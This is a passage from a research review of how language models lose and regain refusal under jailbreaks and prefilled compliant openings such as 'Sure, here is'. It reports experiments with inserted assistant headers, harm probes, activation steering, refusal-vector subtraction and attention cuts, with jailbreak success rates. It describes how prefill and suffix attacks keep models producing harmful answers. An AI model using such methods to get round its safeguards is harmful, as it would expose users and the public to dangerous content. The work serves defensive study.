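They tested this against three kinds of jailbreak. In Gemma-2-9B, compliance fell from 89.3% to 0% for a handwritten prompt, from 62.3% to 5.7% for automatically generated suffixes, and from 94.3% to 11.9% for requests that another model had repeatedly rewritten. Llama-3-8B already resisted the handwritten prompt. Its compliance fell from 29.6% to 3.1% for the suffixes and from 56.6% to 16.2% for the rewritten requests.

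These effects are large, but the rule only strengthens a signal that is already strong enough to cross the threshold. The addition could also begin at the first word of the reply, before the model had committed to an answer. The experiment had no matched random control, and the automatic detector of compliance may have counted some broken text as a success. The results suggest that a direction from the template can influence a reply, but they don't show that it can reverse an answer already under way. Testing that requires control over when the addition starts.

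### Two readings at each depth

*Any-Depth Alignment*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, follows the signal much further into the response. The researchers stopped harmful and benign replies at regular depths and took two readings of the model's activations:

- one at the last token of the reply so far;
- one at a token within an assistant header that they temporarily inserted after it, usually the word that names the role, such as "assistant".

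They cut each reply at 500 tokens and took readings every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 examples to train probes and 60,000 to validate them. Benign replies outnumbered harmful ones two to one.

They first plotted the readings from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Immediately after the request, harmful and benign conversations overlapped. As the replies got longer, the two groups became more mixed at the last generated token but moved apart at the inserted header. The plots use t-SNE, which reduces each activation to two coordinates chosen to keep similar activations close together. The accuracies shown with the plots come from classifiers given only those two coordinates, so they may greatly understate the information in the full activation.

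Probes on the full activations give firmer evidence. A logistic regression at the header identified harmful replies with over 99.5% accuracy in models from several families, while accuracy at the last generated token was consistently and substantially lower. This does not conflict with Leong and colleagues' result, since a token can carry usable information about harm even if harm is easier to detect at the header.

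Part of the gap may arise because the last generated token varies, while the probe at the header always reads the same token. But a newline is also the same every time, and inserting one gave a less clear signal than inserting the header. Inserting just an end-of-turn marker or just the word "assistant" also worked better than a newline. The header tokens therefore seem to collect information about the conversation better than a newline does.

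The researchers trained these probes to distinguish harmful from benign replies. They didn't use the refusal direction or compare replies that the model continued with replies that it refused to continue. High accuracy at the header therefore shows that information about harm is available there, but not that the projection onto the refusal direction is high.

### Refusals after a second header

To find out whether the models would also act on this information, the researchers needed long harmful answers. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests from four benchmarks, which gave answers of more than 3,500 tokens on average. The test then ran as follows:

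1. Give a model the request and the first d tokens of the harmful answer as a prefill.
2. Make a copy of the stream at that point, so that the original can continue unchanged.
3. Insert an assistant header into the copy and generate up to 20 more tokens.
4. Search those tokens for a refusal. If there is one, stop the answer and return the refusal. Otherwise, discard the copy and continue the original.

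To measure refusals without the header, the researchers let the model continue the answer for 50 tokens and searched for stock phrases such as "I cannot". On AdvBench, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill without the header, but more than 95% of the time with it, even after 500 tokens. With the header, its refusal rate stayed at 90% or above across all four benchmarks and for prefills of up to 2,500 tokens.

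The Claude test was less direct than the others because the researchers could not read activations or insert tokens freely through the public interface. Instead, they added a second assistant message after the prefill, containing only the word "assistant", and assumed that the service would put a header before it. The result is good evidence that starting another message restores refusal, but weaker evidence that the header tokens themselves do.

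For Gemma-2-9B, the researchers could insert the real header. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers that each method stopped after 500 tokens.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Deep alignment | 58.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Question about harm | 99.2 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 98.7 |
| Inserted header | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
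| Probe at the inserted header | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

Qi and colleagues' deep alignment method trains a model on harmful answers that switch to a refusal partway through. This helped, but less than inserting the assistant header mid-response in a model without that training. Asking the model whether its previous response was harmful worked even better than the header, so the header is not the only way to get the model to reject what it has just written.

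The last row shows how often the system stopped a harmful answer, not how often the model refused. The system stops an answer when the probe classifies it as harmful, regardless of what the model would have written next. It stopped nearly 100% of harmful answers in every open model, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, although the probes were trained only on the first 500.

To check whether the header makes a model refuse whatever it has been writing, the researchers inserted headers into Gemma's answers to harmless questions. On seven standard benchmarks of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge, at most 0.6% of answers led to a refusal. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, the rate was 6.2%, below the model's ordinary refusal rate of 14.0%. The probe wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of answers on the standard benchmarks and 0.4% on XSTest. These rates serve the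 same purpose as a matched random control for an added vector. They make it unlikely that the earlier refusals were a general reaction to the unfamiliar format.

The researchers also let models write their own answers under four kinds of jailbreak and checked every 25 tokens. An attack counted as successful only if no check led to a refusal or a flag from the probe. The table shows average success rates, in percent, on 50 AdvBench requests.

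| Model | No defense | Inserted header | Probe at the inserted header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5 | 19.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0 | 31.5 | 5.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0 | 60.0 | 2.0 |

The probe's harmful training examples came from the fine-tuned GPT model, as did the prefills in the earlier test, while its benign examples came from other collections. The probe could therefore have learned to recognize that model's style, such as its habit of promising exhaustive detail. But in this test it was almost as successful on harmful answers that four other models wrote in their own words, so style cannot be the whole explanation for its success.

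### A new turn, or a change of course?

*Any-Depth Alignment* interprets the results as evidence that the header gives access to a safety judgment the model keeps throughout its response. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the header also changes the model's situation in addition to giving it a place to collect information.

The inserted sequence lets the model refuse without changing course within its own answer. In Gemma and Qwen, the sequence begins with the marker that ends a turn, so the harmful reply appears to be finished and the model can refuse in a new reply instead of breaking off mid-sentence. In Llama-2 and Ministral, the inserted marker normally closes the user's instruction, so the model may even process the harmful text as part of the user's message.

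A new turn also puts the model back where it usually refuses. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He et al., 2026) measured how much each part of the network raises the odds of refusal words over words of compliance, and how much more it does so for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In six Qwen models, the MLPs had a strong effect just before the first word of the answer, whether or not the model had reasoned first. Probes could identify harmful requests at other positions too, but the push towards refusal was weak at the points measured within the reasoning. An inserted header may therefore work because it creates a new start of an answer, which is also where safety training has most of its effect.

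One example in *Any-Depth Alignment* fits this account. It tracks seven features associated with refusal in Gemma-2 while the model processes a harmful answer. The features were almost inactive throughout the answer, then rose sharply at the inserted header, especially at the role name and the newline after it. This is closer to a measurement of refusal than the probe is, but it covers a single prompt, and the tool that identified the features was fitted to the base model. It also doesn't show whether the header triggered a refusal process that was dormant during the answer or one that normally runs only at the start of a turn.

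The header's success fits all three explanations for compliance after a forced opening. If the trigger is missing at the response tokens, the header supplies tokens where the trigger normally appears. If the model acts on the trigger only near the start of a turn, the header starts a new one. If the text already written outweighs the trigger, the model no longer has to continue that text in a new turn. But the result rules out the idea that a long harmful answer leaves the model unable to refuse for the rest of the conversation.

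Researchers could help separate these possibilities by inserting a newline, a neutral sentence, the role name without an end-of-turn marker, or a complete header, and counting refusals after each. If the role name alone restored refusal, it would be harder to attribute the effect to the end of the old turn. *Any-Depth Alignment* compares several inserted tokens, but only for how accurately a probe can detect harm.

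It is also unclear whether the request or the answer triggers a late refusal. When a harmful request is undisguised, most of these models refuse after the first header. A refusal after the second may be a reaction to the same request, which is still in the context. Jailbreaks are a better test because the models had usually not refused after the first header. In Llama-3.1-8B, later headers cut the average jailbreak success rate from 72.0% to 7.5%, which suggests that the harmful answer gave the model evidence of harm that the disguised request had not. But some of the reduction may have come from giving the model several chances to refuse.

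### When the probe detects harm but the model does not refuse

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe at the inserted header detected nearly all the harmful prefills, but the header was less reliable at making the model refuse. The gap between detection and refusal was also large in Ministral-8B, where jailbreaks succeeded 60.0% of the time with the header and 2.0% of the time with the probe.

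The researchers conclude that DeepSeek has a strong internal representation of safety that it does not express. A simpler explanation is that any model that understands text well will represent dangerous instructions differently from recipes or essays. A probe can detect that difference even if the model has never learned to connect it with refusal, as in the base models that Arditi and colleagues tested.

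Fine-tuning experiments support this explanation. The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B on harmful answers, which weakens refusal, then retested the original probes. The probes still stopped about 90% of harmful prefills in Gemma and nearly all of them in Llama-2. The fine-tuning had added a small set of weights, and switching these off while taking the reading at the header made almost no difference. The information the probe uses therefore survives training that damages refusal, so a successful probe is poor evidence that the model's refusal mechanism still works.

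DeepSeek's result may also depend on the length of the test, which searched only 20 tokens for a refusal. DeepSeek is a reasoning model, so it normally works through a problem in writing before it answers. The researchers say this is why asking such models about their previous response works badly, and it could affect this test too. If the inserted header led DeepSeek to begin reasoning, it might have refused only later, at the start of the answer, where Weng and colleagues found the strongest push towards refusal in Qwen models. The header inserted for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open reasoning model, avoided this problem because it included a marker for the start of the final answer. Letting DeepSeek finish its reasoning before checking the answer would show whether it rarely refuses or refuses too late for the test to detect.

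## Adding the signal back during a compliant response

An inserted header may restore refusal by ending the harmful answer and starting a new turn, so it doesn't show whether a stronger refusal signal would be enough by itself. Activation addition tests this more directly because it changes the model's activations without changing the text. Kwon ran the most detailed tests of this kind, on short replies from small models. Adding a harm direction made the model refuse about half of the harmful requests when the addition included the tokens of the forced opening, and almost none otherwise. Yang and colleagues intervened much more strongly after 500 tokens of a harmful answer and prevented most of the harmful continuations.

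### Vector, layer, tokens and strength

An experimenter has to choose which vector to add, at which layer, at which tokens and how strongly. In symbols, Kwon's harm-direction tests changed the activation at token t as follows:

x′ₜ = xₜ + αn·d̂ if t is one of the chosen tokens, and x′ₜ = xₜ otherwise

Here d̂ is the unit-length refusal direction, n is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the strength. At α = 1, the added vector is about as long as the activation it changes. That is a large disturbance, so the matched random control is essential.

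How to interpret a restored refusal depends on which vector was added. If adding a harm direction restores refusal, the later layers can still turn information about harm into a refusal. A vector taken from activations recorded while the model was writing a refusal may restore refusal only by supplying the wording.

The layer matters because an addition can only affect the layers above it. In a first search on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, adding the harm direction restored refusal for 40% of harmful requests at layer 8, 3% at layer 10, 70% at layer 12 and 23% at layer 14, using the best strength for each layer. In Phi-3-mini, layer 10 was the best of the four, at 53%. Because nearby layers differ so much, failure at one layer is weak evidence that the vector cannot restore refusal.

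A model predicts each token from the activation at the previous token, so adding the vector at the last word of "Sure, here is" can change the first word the model writes. If the addition starts one token later, that first word is already fixed. The changed activations can also affect later tokens, which can attend to them.

### Restoring the harm direction

In the main test, Kwon added the harm direction at every response token, including the forced opening, for 100 AdvBench requests. At layer 12 and α = 1, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 48% of the requests, compared with at most 7% without the addition. Adding random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the harm direction, led to an average refusal rate of 14%, which is 34 percentage points lower than with the harm direction (95% confidence interval 22 to 46). At layer 8 and α = 1.5, the refusal rate was 33% with the harm direction and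 16% with the random vectors.

Refusal rates for Kwon's 24 random vectors ranged from 0% to 60%, so the result of an experiment with only one could have depended heavily on which vector was used. On average, the random vectors account for between a quarter and a half of the refusals in these two tests.

Kwon had picked these layers and strengths because they did well in the first search, which used some of the same requests, so the 48% could be inflated. To check, Kwon computed a new harm direction from 200 requests and tested it on 100 others. The refusal rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random vectors, and the confidence interval for the difference was 16 to 41 points. Most of the effect carries over to new requests.

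Adding the harm direction had much less effect on harmless requests with the same opening. The model refused 12% of them with the direction added at layer 12 and 3% with random vectors added. The direction's effect therefore depends on the request, and the later layers seem to combine the added signal with information about what the user asked.

These results come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. When Kwon let the model sample instead, adding the harm direction restored refusal in 21% of cases, compared with 50% in the matching greedy test. Without the forced opening, the model refused every request even when sampling, so the restored refusals are less stable than ordinary ones.

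### Which tokens have to change

To find out where the addition mattered, Kwon used a window of 22 tokens, made up of the four opening tokens and 18 generated tokens. The table shows the refusal rate for 100 harmful requests, with all additions made at layer 12. Without any addition, the rate was 3%.

| Tokens changed | Strength (α) | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 0.5 | 0% |
| All 22 | 1 | 41% |
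| First half | 1 | 42% |
| Every other token | 1 | 1% |
| First half | 2 | 47% |
| Every other token | 2 | 48% |
| Second half | 2 | 6% |

The vector must reach a certain strength at each token to have any effect, so the total amount added does not explain the pattern. Adding it at strength 1 over half the window gave 42% refusal, while adding the same total at strength 0.5 over the whole window gave 0%.

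Kwon concludes that the prefill controls the response through an early window, the first half of these 22 tokens, which covers the opening and about seven generated tokens. The exact boundary was unimportant in a follow-up on 60 requests. Refusal was 50% when Kwon changed only the first third of the window, 57% for the first half and 50% for the whole window.

Another follow-up complicates this conclusion. When Kwon added the harm direction to the early generated tokens but not the opening, the model refused at most 3% of the time, compared with 57% when the opening was included. Adding the direction to only the second half of the window also leaves out the opening and worked no better, so that failure may have nothing to do with how late those tokens come. The comparison shows that the opening tokens matter, but not whether the model becomes less responsive to the direction as the answer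 gets longer. Adding the direction to the opening and the second half, but not the tokens between them, would help to separate the two explanations.

Adding the harm direction to only the opening tokens is not enough either. When the addition covered the opening and just the first generated token, the refusal rate was 10%. The addition works only if it covers the opening and the next several tokens.

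One likely reason is that, if the addition leaves out the opening, the model writes another word of a compliant answer before the vector can affect anything. The model can also still attend to the unchanged opening at every later step, so the opening can keep supporting the compliant answer.

The short test may also miss some refusals. Kim, Park and Choi found in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* that models given an unfinished harmful sentence systematically delay refusal until the sentence ends. A model may still be in its first sentence eighteen tokens after "Sure, here is". If the same delay applies within the model's own reply, adding the signal back could cause a refusal that comes too late for Kwon's test to count.

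The response's opening also affects how well the addition works. Adding the same harm direction vector at the same strength restored refusal in 86% of cases after the single word "Sure," but in only 6% to 12% after a longer opening that promised a detailed guide. Each test used 50 requests.

### Transferring a refuse-state

A harm direction carries only one kind of information, and the model may need more than that to return to refusing. Kwon therefore recorded activations early in ordinary refusals and early in prefilled compliant responses to the same requests, then took the difference between their averages:

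d = (mean activation early in a refusal) − (mean activation early in a compliant response)

This vector, the refuse-state, can include the wording and tone of a refusal as well as a judgement about harm. Kwon computed it from 260 requests and added it during prefilled responses to 100 other requests. The table shows refusal rates for two models.

| Tokens changed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
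| None | about 0% | 1% |
| Onset of the response only | 13% | 4% |
| Early window | 74% | 69% |
| Whole response | 78% | 71% |
| Matched random control | 0% | 2% |

The refuse-state works much better than the harm direction, and the random control has almost no effect.

It is unclear whether this addition covered the opening. According to Kwon's main text, it went into the "early generated window", which suggests that it covered only generated tokens. But according to the appendix, it used the same token bands as the position test, and the first half of that test's window includes the opening.

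If the addition included the opening, the result does not conflict with the 3% result. Both vectors would have been added at the same tokens, and the refuse-state would be the more effective of the two. If the addition left out the opening, the refuse-state restored refusal at the same tokens where the harm direction failed. That would be strong evidence that a model can still respond to a refusal signal after it has begun to comply. The appendix is more specific about the positions, so the 74% result is not safe evidence that refusal returns when the opening is unchanged.

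Kwon also did not report adding the refuse-state to the second half alone. The small difference between 74% and 78% means that the later tokens contribute little once the early ones have changed, but they might still have some effect by themselves.

The refuse-state vector seems to affect the model's decision to refuse, not just its wording, even though it comes partly from the text of refusals. With the same forced opening, adding the vector raised refusal of harmless requests from 12% to 18%, while refusal of harmful ones rose to 75%. If the vector only made the model write stock phrases, it should have affected both groups similarly.

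Besides counting refusal phrases, Kwon automatically checked the responses for harmful instructions. In Qwen, about half of the responses contained such instructions under the controls that had no effect, compared with at most 18% under the interventions that worked. The check was less informative for Phi-3-mini, where the rate was only 13% to 18% even under the controls. After the harm direction was added, some replies that did not count as refusals were evasions, such as a guide whose steps contained no real information, so the phrase count probably understates the effect.

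The opposite error is harder to rule out with 18 tokens. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that, after harmful fine-tuning, a coding model could show strong refusal-opening signals in a reply and still go on to give harmful content. Kwon's tests show that the model started to refuse, but only a longer reply would show whether it kept refusing.

### Interventions that restore refusal less selectively

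Kwon also replaced the whole activation at the start of the response with the average activation from the end of harmful requests. Refusal returned in 97% to 100% of cases at every layer tested, in both Qwen and Phi-3-mini. But the average activation from the end of harmless requests worked equally well, so the refusals did not depend on information about harm in the replacement. Kwon attributes the result to a general disruption of the continuation, which lets the model return to refusing.

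Another possibility is that the replacement activations act like a new header, since both came from the last token before a reply, where the model is about to start its answer. The model then attends to the harmful request again and refuses. An activation from the middle of an ordinary answer would be a useful control. If it also restored refusal, disruption would be the better explanation.

Adding the harm direction to every token, including the request, is also less selective. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 48% to 58%, but refusal of harmless ones rose from 12% to 40%. The extra additions change how the model represents the request, so a harmless request starts to look harmful. When Kwon left the request alone, the model could still use the original information about it.

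When the vector was added only at response tokens, raising its strength α from 1 to 1.5 increased refusal of harmful requests to 74%, but also increased refusal of harmless ones to 28%. At α = 2, the model stopped producing coherent text. The useful range of α for this vector is therefore narrow, at least in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### How an added vector reaches the output

An added vector can cause a refusal only if later layers carry its effect to the next-token prediction. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced this process in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They computed a refusal vector using Arditi and colleagues' method, then added it to cause refusals and subtracted it to prevent them.

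A refusal vector could work by changing the attention scores, which determine how much weight a head gives each earlier token, or by changing the values the head takes from those tokens.

To separate these routes, the researchers ran the model twice at each step, once with the vector and once without. They then put the attention scores from the unmodified run into the steered one, so that the vector could not affect which tokens the heads attended to. This made steering only 8.83% less effective on average, while doing the same with the values made it 64% less effective. Removing only the vector's direct contribution to the values reduced the steering effect by 47%, and removing its direct contribution to the MLPs reduced it by about 45%.

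The vector thus works mainly through the information that attention heads carry and through the MLPs. The adversarial suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied drew attention away from the request. Adding a refusal vector probably supplies a substitute for the information lost as a result, rather than turning attention back to the request.

The arithmetic of attention also suggests why the choice of tokens matters. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector s to a set of tokens C. Leaving out a normalization step, the output of a head at token t is

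oₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼxⱼW + (Σⱼ∈C aₜⱼ)sW

Here aₜⱼ is the share of attention that token t gives to token j, and W is the matrix that turns an activation into what the head carries over. For each token t, the shares add up to one. If the experimenter changes every token, as Cheng and colleagues did, the sum in brackets is one, so the head passes on the vector at full strength wherever it attends. If the experimenter changes only a few response tokens and the head gives them 20% of its attention, it passes on a fifth as much.

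This dilution would weaken a late addition, because most of the earlier text is unchanged. It cannot be the only factor, since the vector also acts on the current token directly through the MLPs. Cheng and colleagues did not test additions that start partway through a reply.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) also found that the effect of steering travels through a small part of the network. Subtracting a refusal vector at every token lowered refusal from 98% to 3%. When the effect could pass only through a selected 4% of the connections, refusal still fell to 9%, while a random set of the same size transmitted none of the effect. These connections carry the effect of an artificial vector, and ordinary refusals may use others.

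Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tested how long the effect of a single addition lasts in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They added a harm direction at layer 10 of 19 and estimated the log-probability of refusal words from the activations at each later layer. The addition raised this estimate by 1.70 at layer 10 and by 0.62 at layer 14, but the effect had disappeared by the output.

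When Kompella and Mahajan repeated the addition at every generated token, the model refused 65% of harmful requests that it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for random vectors. It refused only 4% of harmless requests. The added vector was about 27% as long as a typical activation, much shorter than in Kwon's tests. Both studies found that a sustained addition works better than a brief one. But Kompella and Mahajan started at the first generated token and used no forced opening, so the model did not have to abandon an answer it had already begun.

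### More than one direction for refusal

Kwon also tried to restore refusal with a vector that separates refusing from complying, a more obvious choice than the harm direction. This vector is the difference between the average activations for the harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused and for those it answered under the weak prefill "I understand you're asking". Adding it after "Sure, here is" restored refusal in at most 7% of cases at layer 12 and in none at layer 27.

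Kompella and Mahajan found a similar result in Sarvam-30B. They computed a direction from refused and answered requests at the point of decision. It distinguished the two groups well but caused a refusal in at most one of five cases. In both models, a direction for harm was better at changing the decision than a direction that described the decision.

These failures do not show that refusal directions in general cannot work. Kwon's vector came from only 70 requests and separated the two groups poorly, with an AUC of 0.65. Averages from groups that small are also noisy. Kwon also did not test the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues.

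Other evidence suggests that many directions can cause refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed 11 such directions, for categories that included hate speech, help with crimes, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. As the strength increased, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together.

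When the researchers instead removed the direction for safety refusals, the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that it should decline for other reasons, such as missing information, so these refusals must depend partly on something else. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a core of features shared across the categories of refusal, along with others specific to certain kinds. Adding any of the directions may activate the shared core, which would explain why their effects are so similar.

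The directions do differ in the style of refusal they produce. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B into components and added one of them while the model responded to prompts about itself. As the strength of the added component increased, words associated with harmful content rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, although the model kept refusing more than 80% of the time. This kind of change could affect a phrase count without changing whether the model refuses.

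### Correcting the signal after 500 tokens

Kwon's responses were too short to test an addition deep into an answer. Yang and colleagues used harmful answers written by another model, gave the first 500 tokens to the target model as a prefill, and let it write up to 512 more. Their intervention, J-Anchor, uses the word-based refusal and harmfulness signals that they had tracked along forced openings. It adjusts the activations in several steps:

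1. At the assistant header, before the prefill, it measures the model's refusal and harmfulness scores.
2. If these are high enough for the request to count as risky, it sets a target for each of several refusal directions.
3. At later tokens, it compares each direction's current score with the target.
4. If the score has dropped too low, it adds enough of the direction to reach the target.

The target for refusal direction i is

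zᵢ* = ρ · max(refusal score for direction i at the header, harmfulness score at the header)

The constant ρ was 2 or 3, depending on the model. The correction applies at many layers, from about 40% to 85% of the way through the network, so it is a much larger intervention than Kwon's.

To see which tokens mattered, the researchers limited the corrections to either the prefill or the tokens the model generated. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier labeled harmful, as a range over three sets of harmful requests.

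| Tokens corrected | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0–91.7 | 88.0–90.4 |
| Prefill only | 7.0–18.2 | 5.0–12.8 |
| Generated tokens only | 1.0–4.8 | 2.0–8.2 |
| Both | 0.0–1.0 | 0.0–2.5 |

Few continuations were harmful, even though correcting only the generated tokens left the activations over all 500 tokens of the harmful answer unchanged. This looks like the opposite of Kwon's result, in which the harm direction had almost no effect without the opening. The two studies used different models, numbers of layers, intervention strengths and reply lengths, any of which could explain the difference.

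Kwon counted refusals, while Yang and colleagues counted harmful continuations, so a model could pass their test without refusing if it produced nonsense or changed the subject. They compared several interventions on one of the sets, StrongREJECT, again after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows the percentage of harmful continuations. In the last three rows, they applied corrections at both the prefill and the generated tokens.

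| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
| Fixed refusal vector, one layer | 87.5 | 93.9 | 91.1 | 67.7 |
| Random directions, many layers | 80.5 | 0.3 | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| One harmful-minus-harmless direction per layer | 4.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 17.9 |
| J-Anchor | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

In Gemma, random directions worked as well as the refusal directions, so disturbance alone could explain the result there. In the other three models, the choice of direction clearly mattered. The control is imperfect because the random directions followed the same rule but used their own scores at the header, so their corrections may have differed in size from those for the refusal directions. The researchers also ran this control only for the full intervention, not for the corrections limited to generated tokens, which are the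 most important test for late refusal.

The fixed refusal vector and the single direction per layer gave very different results, although both come from the difference between harmful and harmless requests near the start of the reply. Yang and colleagues added the fixed vector at one layer and at half its natural strength, because full strength caused too many refusals of harmless requests. They applied the per-layer directions at many layers, with a strength tuned for each model. The fixed vector's failure is therefore weak evidence that the direction itself is wrong for the middle of a response.

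A strong correction can damage a model's normal processing. When the researchers applied J-Anchor to every request instead of only risky ones, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 87% to 43%. Some of the reduction in harmful text may come from such damage.

### Comparing the results with the three explanations

If compliance continues only because the trigger for refusal is missing, restoring the trigger to its normal level should be enough to cause a refusal. Yang and colleagues found some evidence that the later layers can still respond to a refusal signal after 500 tokens, at least in Llama and Qwen. But their targets were well above the normal level. In Llama-3.1-8B, for attacks that failed without any intervention, the average refusal score at the header was 3.55 at one of the middle layers, and the average harmfulness score was 3.38. With ρ = 3, these scores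 would give a target above 10.

They also tested targets based only on the refusal scores at the header, leaving out harmfulness. In Llama, 31% to 44% of the continuations were harmful, even though the targets were still three times the header scores. This suggests either that a missing refusal signal is only part of the problem or that these word-based scores miss some of the signal that normally causes a refusal.

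Late corrections can succeed, which does not fit well with the idea that a model can act on the signal only near the start of its turn. The model may still need more of the signal later in its turn. Kwon's 6% for the second half of the response does not clearly support this, because that test also left out the opening, and a test on early generated tokens that left it out was equally unsuccessful.

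Kwon's results best fit the idea that the text already written outweighs the signal. The same vector restored refusal far more often after "Sure," than after a longer promise of help, and it worked only when it also changed the activations at the opening. The strength threshold is weaker evidence because we would expect some threshold under any explanation. Under greedy decoding, the output changes only when a refusal word becomes more probable than the compliant one.

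All of this evidence comes from small models. Kwon ran the full set of tests only on models of 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues used models of up to about 8 billion. A literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that adds the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues at a fixed strength and varies only how many compliant tokens come first. Adding the direction after 5, 20, 100 and 500 tokens, with matched random controls and replies long enough to finish several sentences, would show whether the required strength rises with the number of compliant tokens. Repeating each test with the direction also added to the first few words of the response would show how much of any difference is due to those words.

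## How the opening words keep the model complying

If the opening words outweigh the refusal signal, they may do so by making a compliant continuation more likely or by suppressing a trained refusal. The fading refusal signal that Yang and colleagues measured is consistent with both explanations. Kwon tried to separate them by blocking the opening's influence on later words, first in chat models and then in base models.

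### Removing attention to the opening

To decide how much attention token t gives to each available token j, an attention head computes a score sₜⱼ and converts the scores into shares:

aₜⱼ = exp(sₜⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₜₖ)

To weaken the link to the opening, Kwon added ln(1 − λ) to the attention scores of the opening's tokens, which multiplies each of their exponentials by 1 − λ. At λ = 1, the opening receives no attention and the other tokens' shares grow proportionally. Early response tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the opening only about 8% of their attention on average, so the other shares grow by about a tenth.

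In the main test, Kwon used 100 harmful requests and removed this attention in every layer and head during the first half of an 18-token reply. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention to prompt tokens. Matching the amount mattered because a few tokens, such as those of the chat template, attract far more attention than the opening does. The table shows how often the model refused and how often an automatic check found harmful instructions.

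| Attention removed | Refusal | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| To the opening, first half of the reply | 24% | 18% |
| To the opening, second half of the reply | 4% | 53% |
| To the opening, whole reply | 29% | 3% |
| Half of that to the opening, first half of the reply | 3% | 49% |
| Equal amount elsewhere, first half of the reply | 1% | 50% |

The control figures are averages over three runs. Compared with one of those runs, the early cut raised refusal by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 30). The result was almost the same for Phi-3-mini, where refusal rose from 1% to 25% with the early cut and stayed at 1% with the control. The cut had little effect on harmless requests with the same opening, where Qwen's refusal rate rose from 0% to 4%, although this test used only 24 requests.

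Cutting off the opening's influence stopped harmful answers more reliably than it produced refusals. When the cut covered the whole reply, at least 68% of the replies neither refused nor contained harmful instructions. The opening therefore helps to keep the harmful answer going.

By the second half of the reply, the model has written several compliant words of its own. Later tokens can attend to those words, which probably explains why removing attention to the opening no longer matters.

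The experiment cannot show how compliance starts, because the cut applies only to tokens that the model generates. The model predicts its first new word from the activation at "is", the last token of the opening, so the opening has its full effect on that word. The word then stays in the context and can influence everything after it, which may be one reason most replies still did not become refusals.

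Kwon matched the control for token count and amount of attention, but not for distance from the new text. The opening comes immediately before that text, and a model needs nearby words to finish a sentence. Losing them may therefore disrupt a reply more than losing earlier words, regardless of what they mean. A coherence score stayed at 0.96 or above, but it measures only repetition, so a reply could score well even if it no longer followed from the start of its sentence.

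### The same test in base models

If the opening worked only by suppressing a trained refusal, removing attention to it should make little difference in a base model. Kwon therefore repeated the test on base versions of Qwen2.5, using plain text without a chat template. These models do not normally refuse, so Kwon measured the share of replies that contained harmful instructions.

| Model | No cut | Early cut | Equal amount elsewhere | Late cut |
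|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 16% | 0% | 23% | 4% |

The early cut removed 61% of harmful replies in the smaller base model, 56% in the larger base model, and 65% in the small chat model. So harmful replies depend on the opening to a similar degree with and without safety training.

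This favors the explanation that the model keeps complying because it is simply continuing the text. In ordinary text, instructions usually follow a promise to give them, so a base model that can attend to the promise tends to write them. The small chat model appears to do the same. Safety training seems mainly to change what happens when the compliant continuation becomes less likely. The chat model then sometimes refuses, while the base model writes a worse answer.

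The comparison is stronger evidence about harmful content than about refusal. Ordinary continuation is enough to explain why the harmful answer depends on the opening, but the chat model's opening could also suppress refusal. A base model cannot be used to test this second effect because it has no trained refusal to measure.

The Qwen base models may also not be completely free of safety training. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, gave base models the start of a harmful answer and checked the continuations for refusals and warnings. These appeared in 48% of cases for Qwen2.5-14B, 40% for Qwen2.5-32B and 19% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suspect that Qwen's original training text included examples of safe behavior. A base model from another family would make a cleaner comparison.

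The 7B chat model behaved differently from the small one. It still refused 24% of the harmful requests after the forced opening. The early cut left refusal almost unchanged at 20% but eliminated harmful instructions, while the late cut reduced them from 16% to 4%. Kwon concludes that the early part of the reply matters most at this size too, and that only some models use refusal as a fallback. The second conclusion has better support, since the late cut clearly had an effect in this model.

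### Where the freed probability goes

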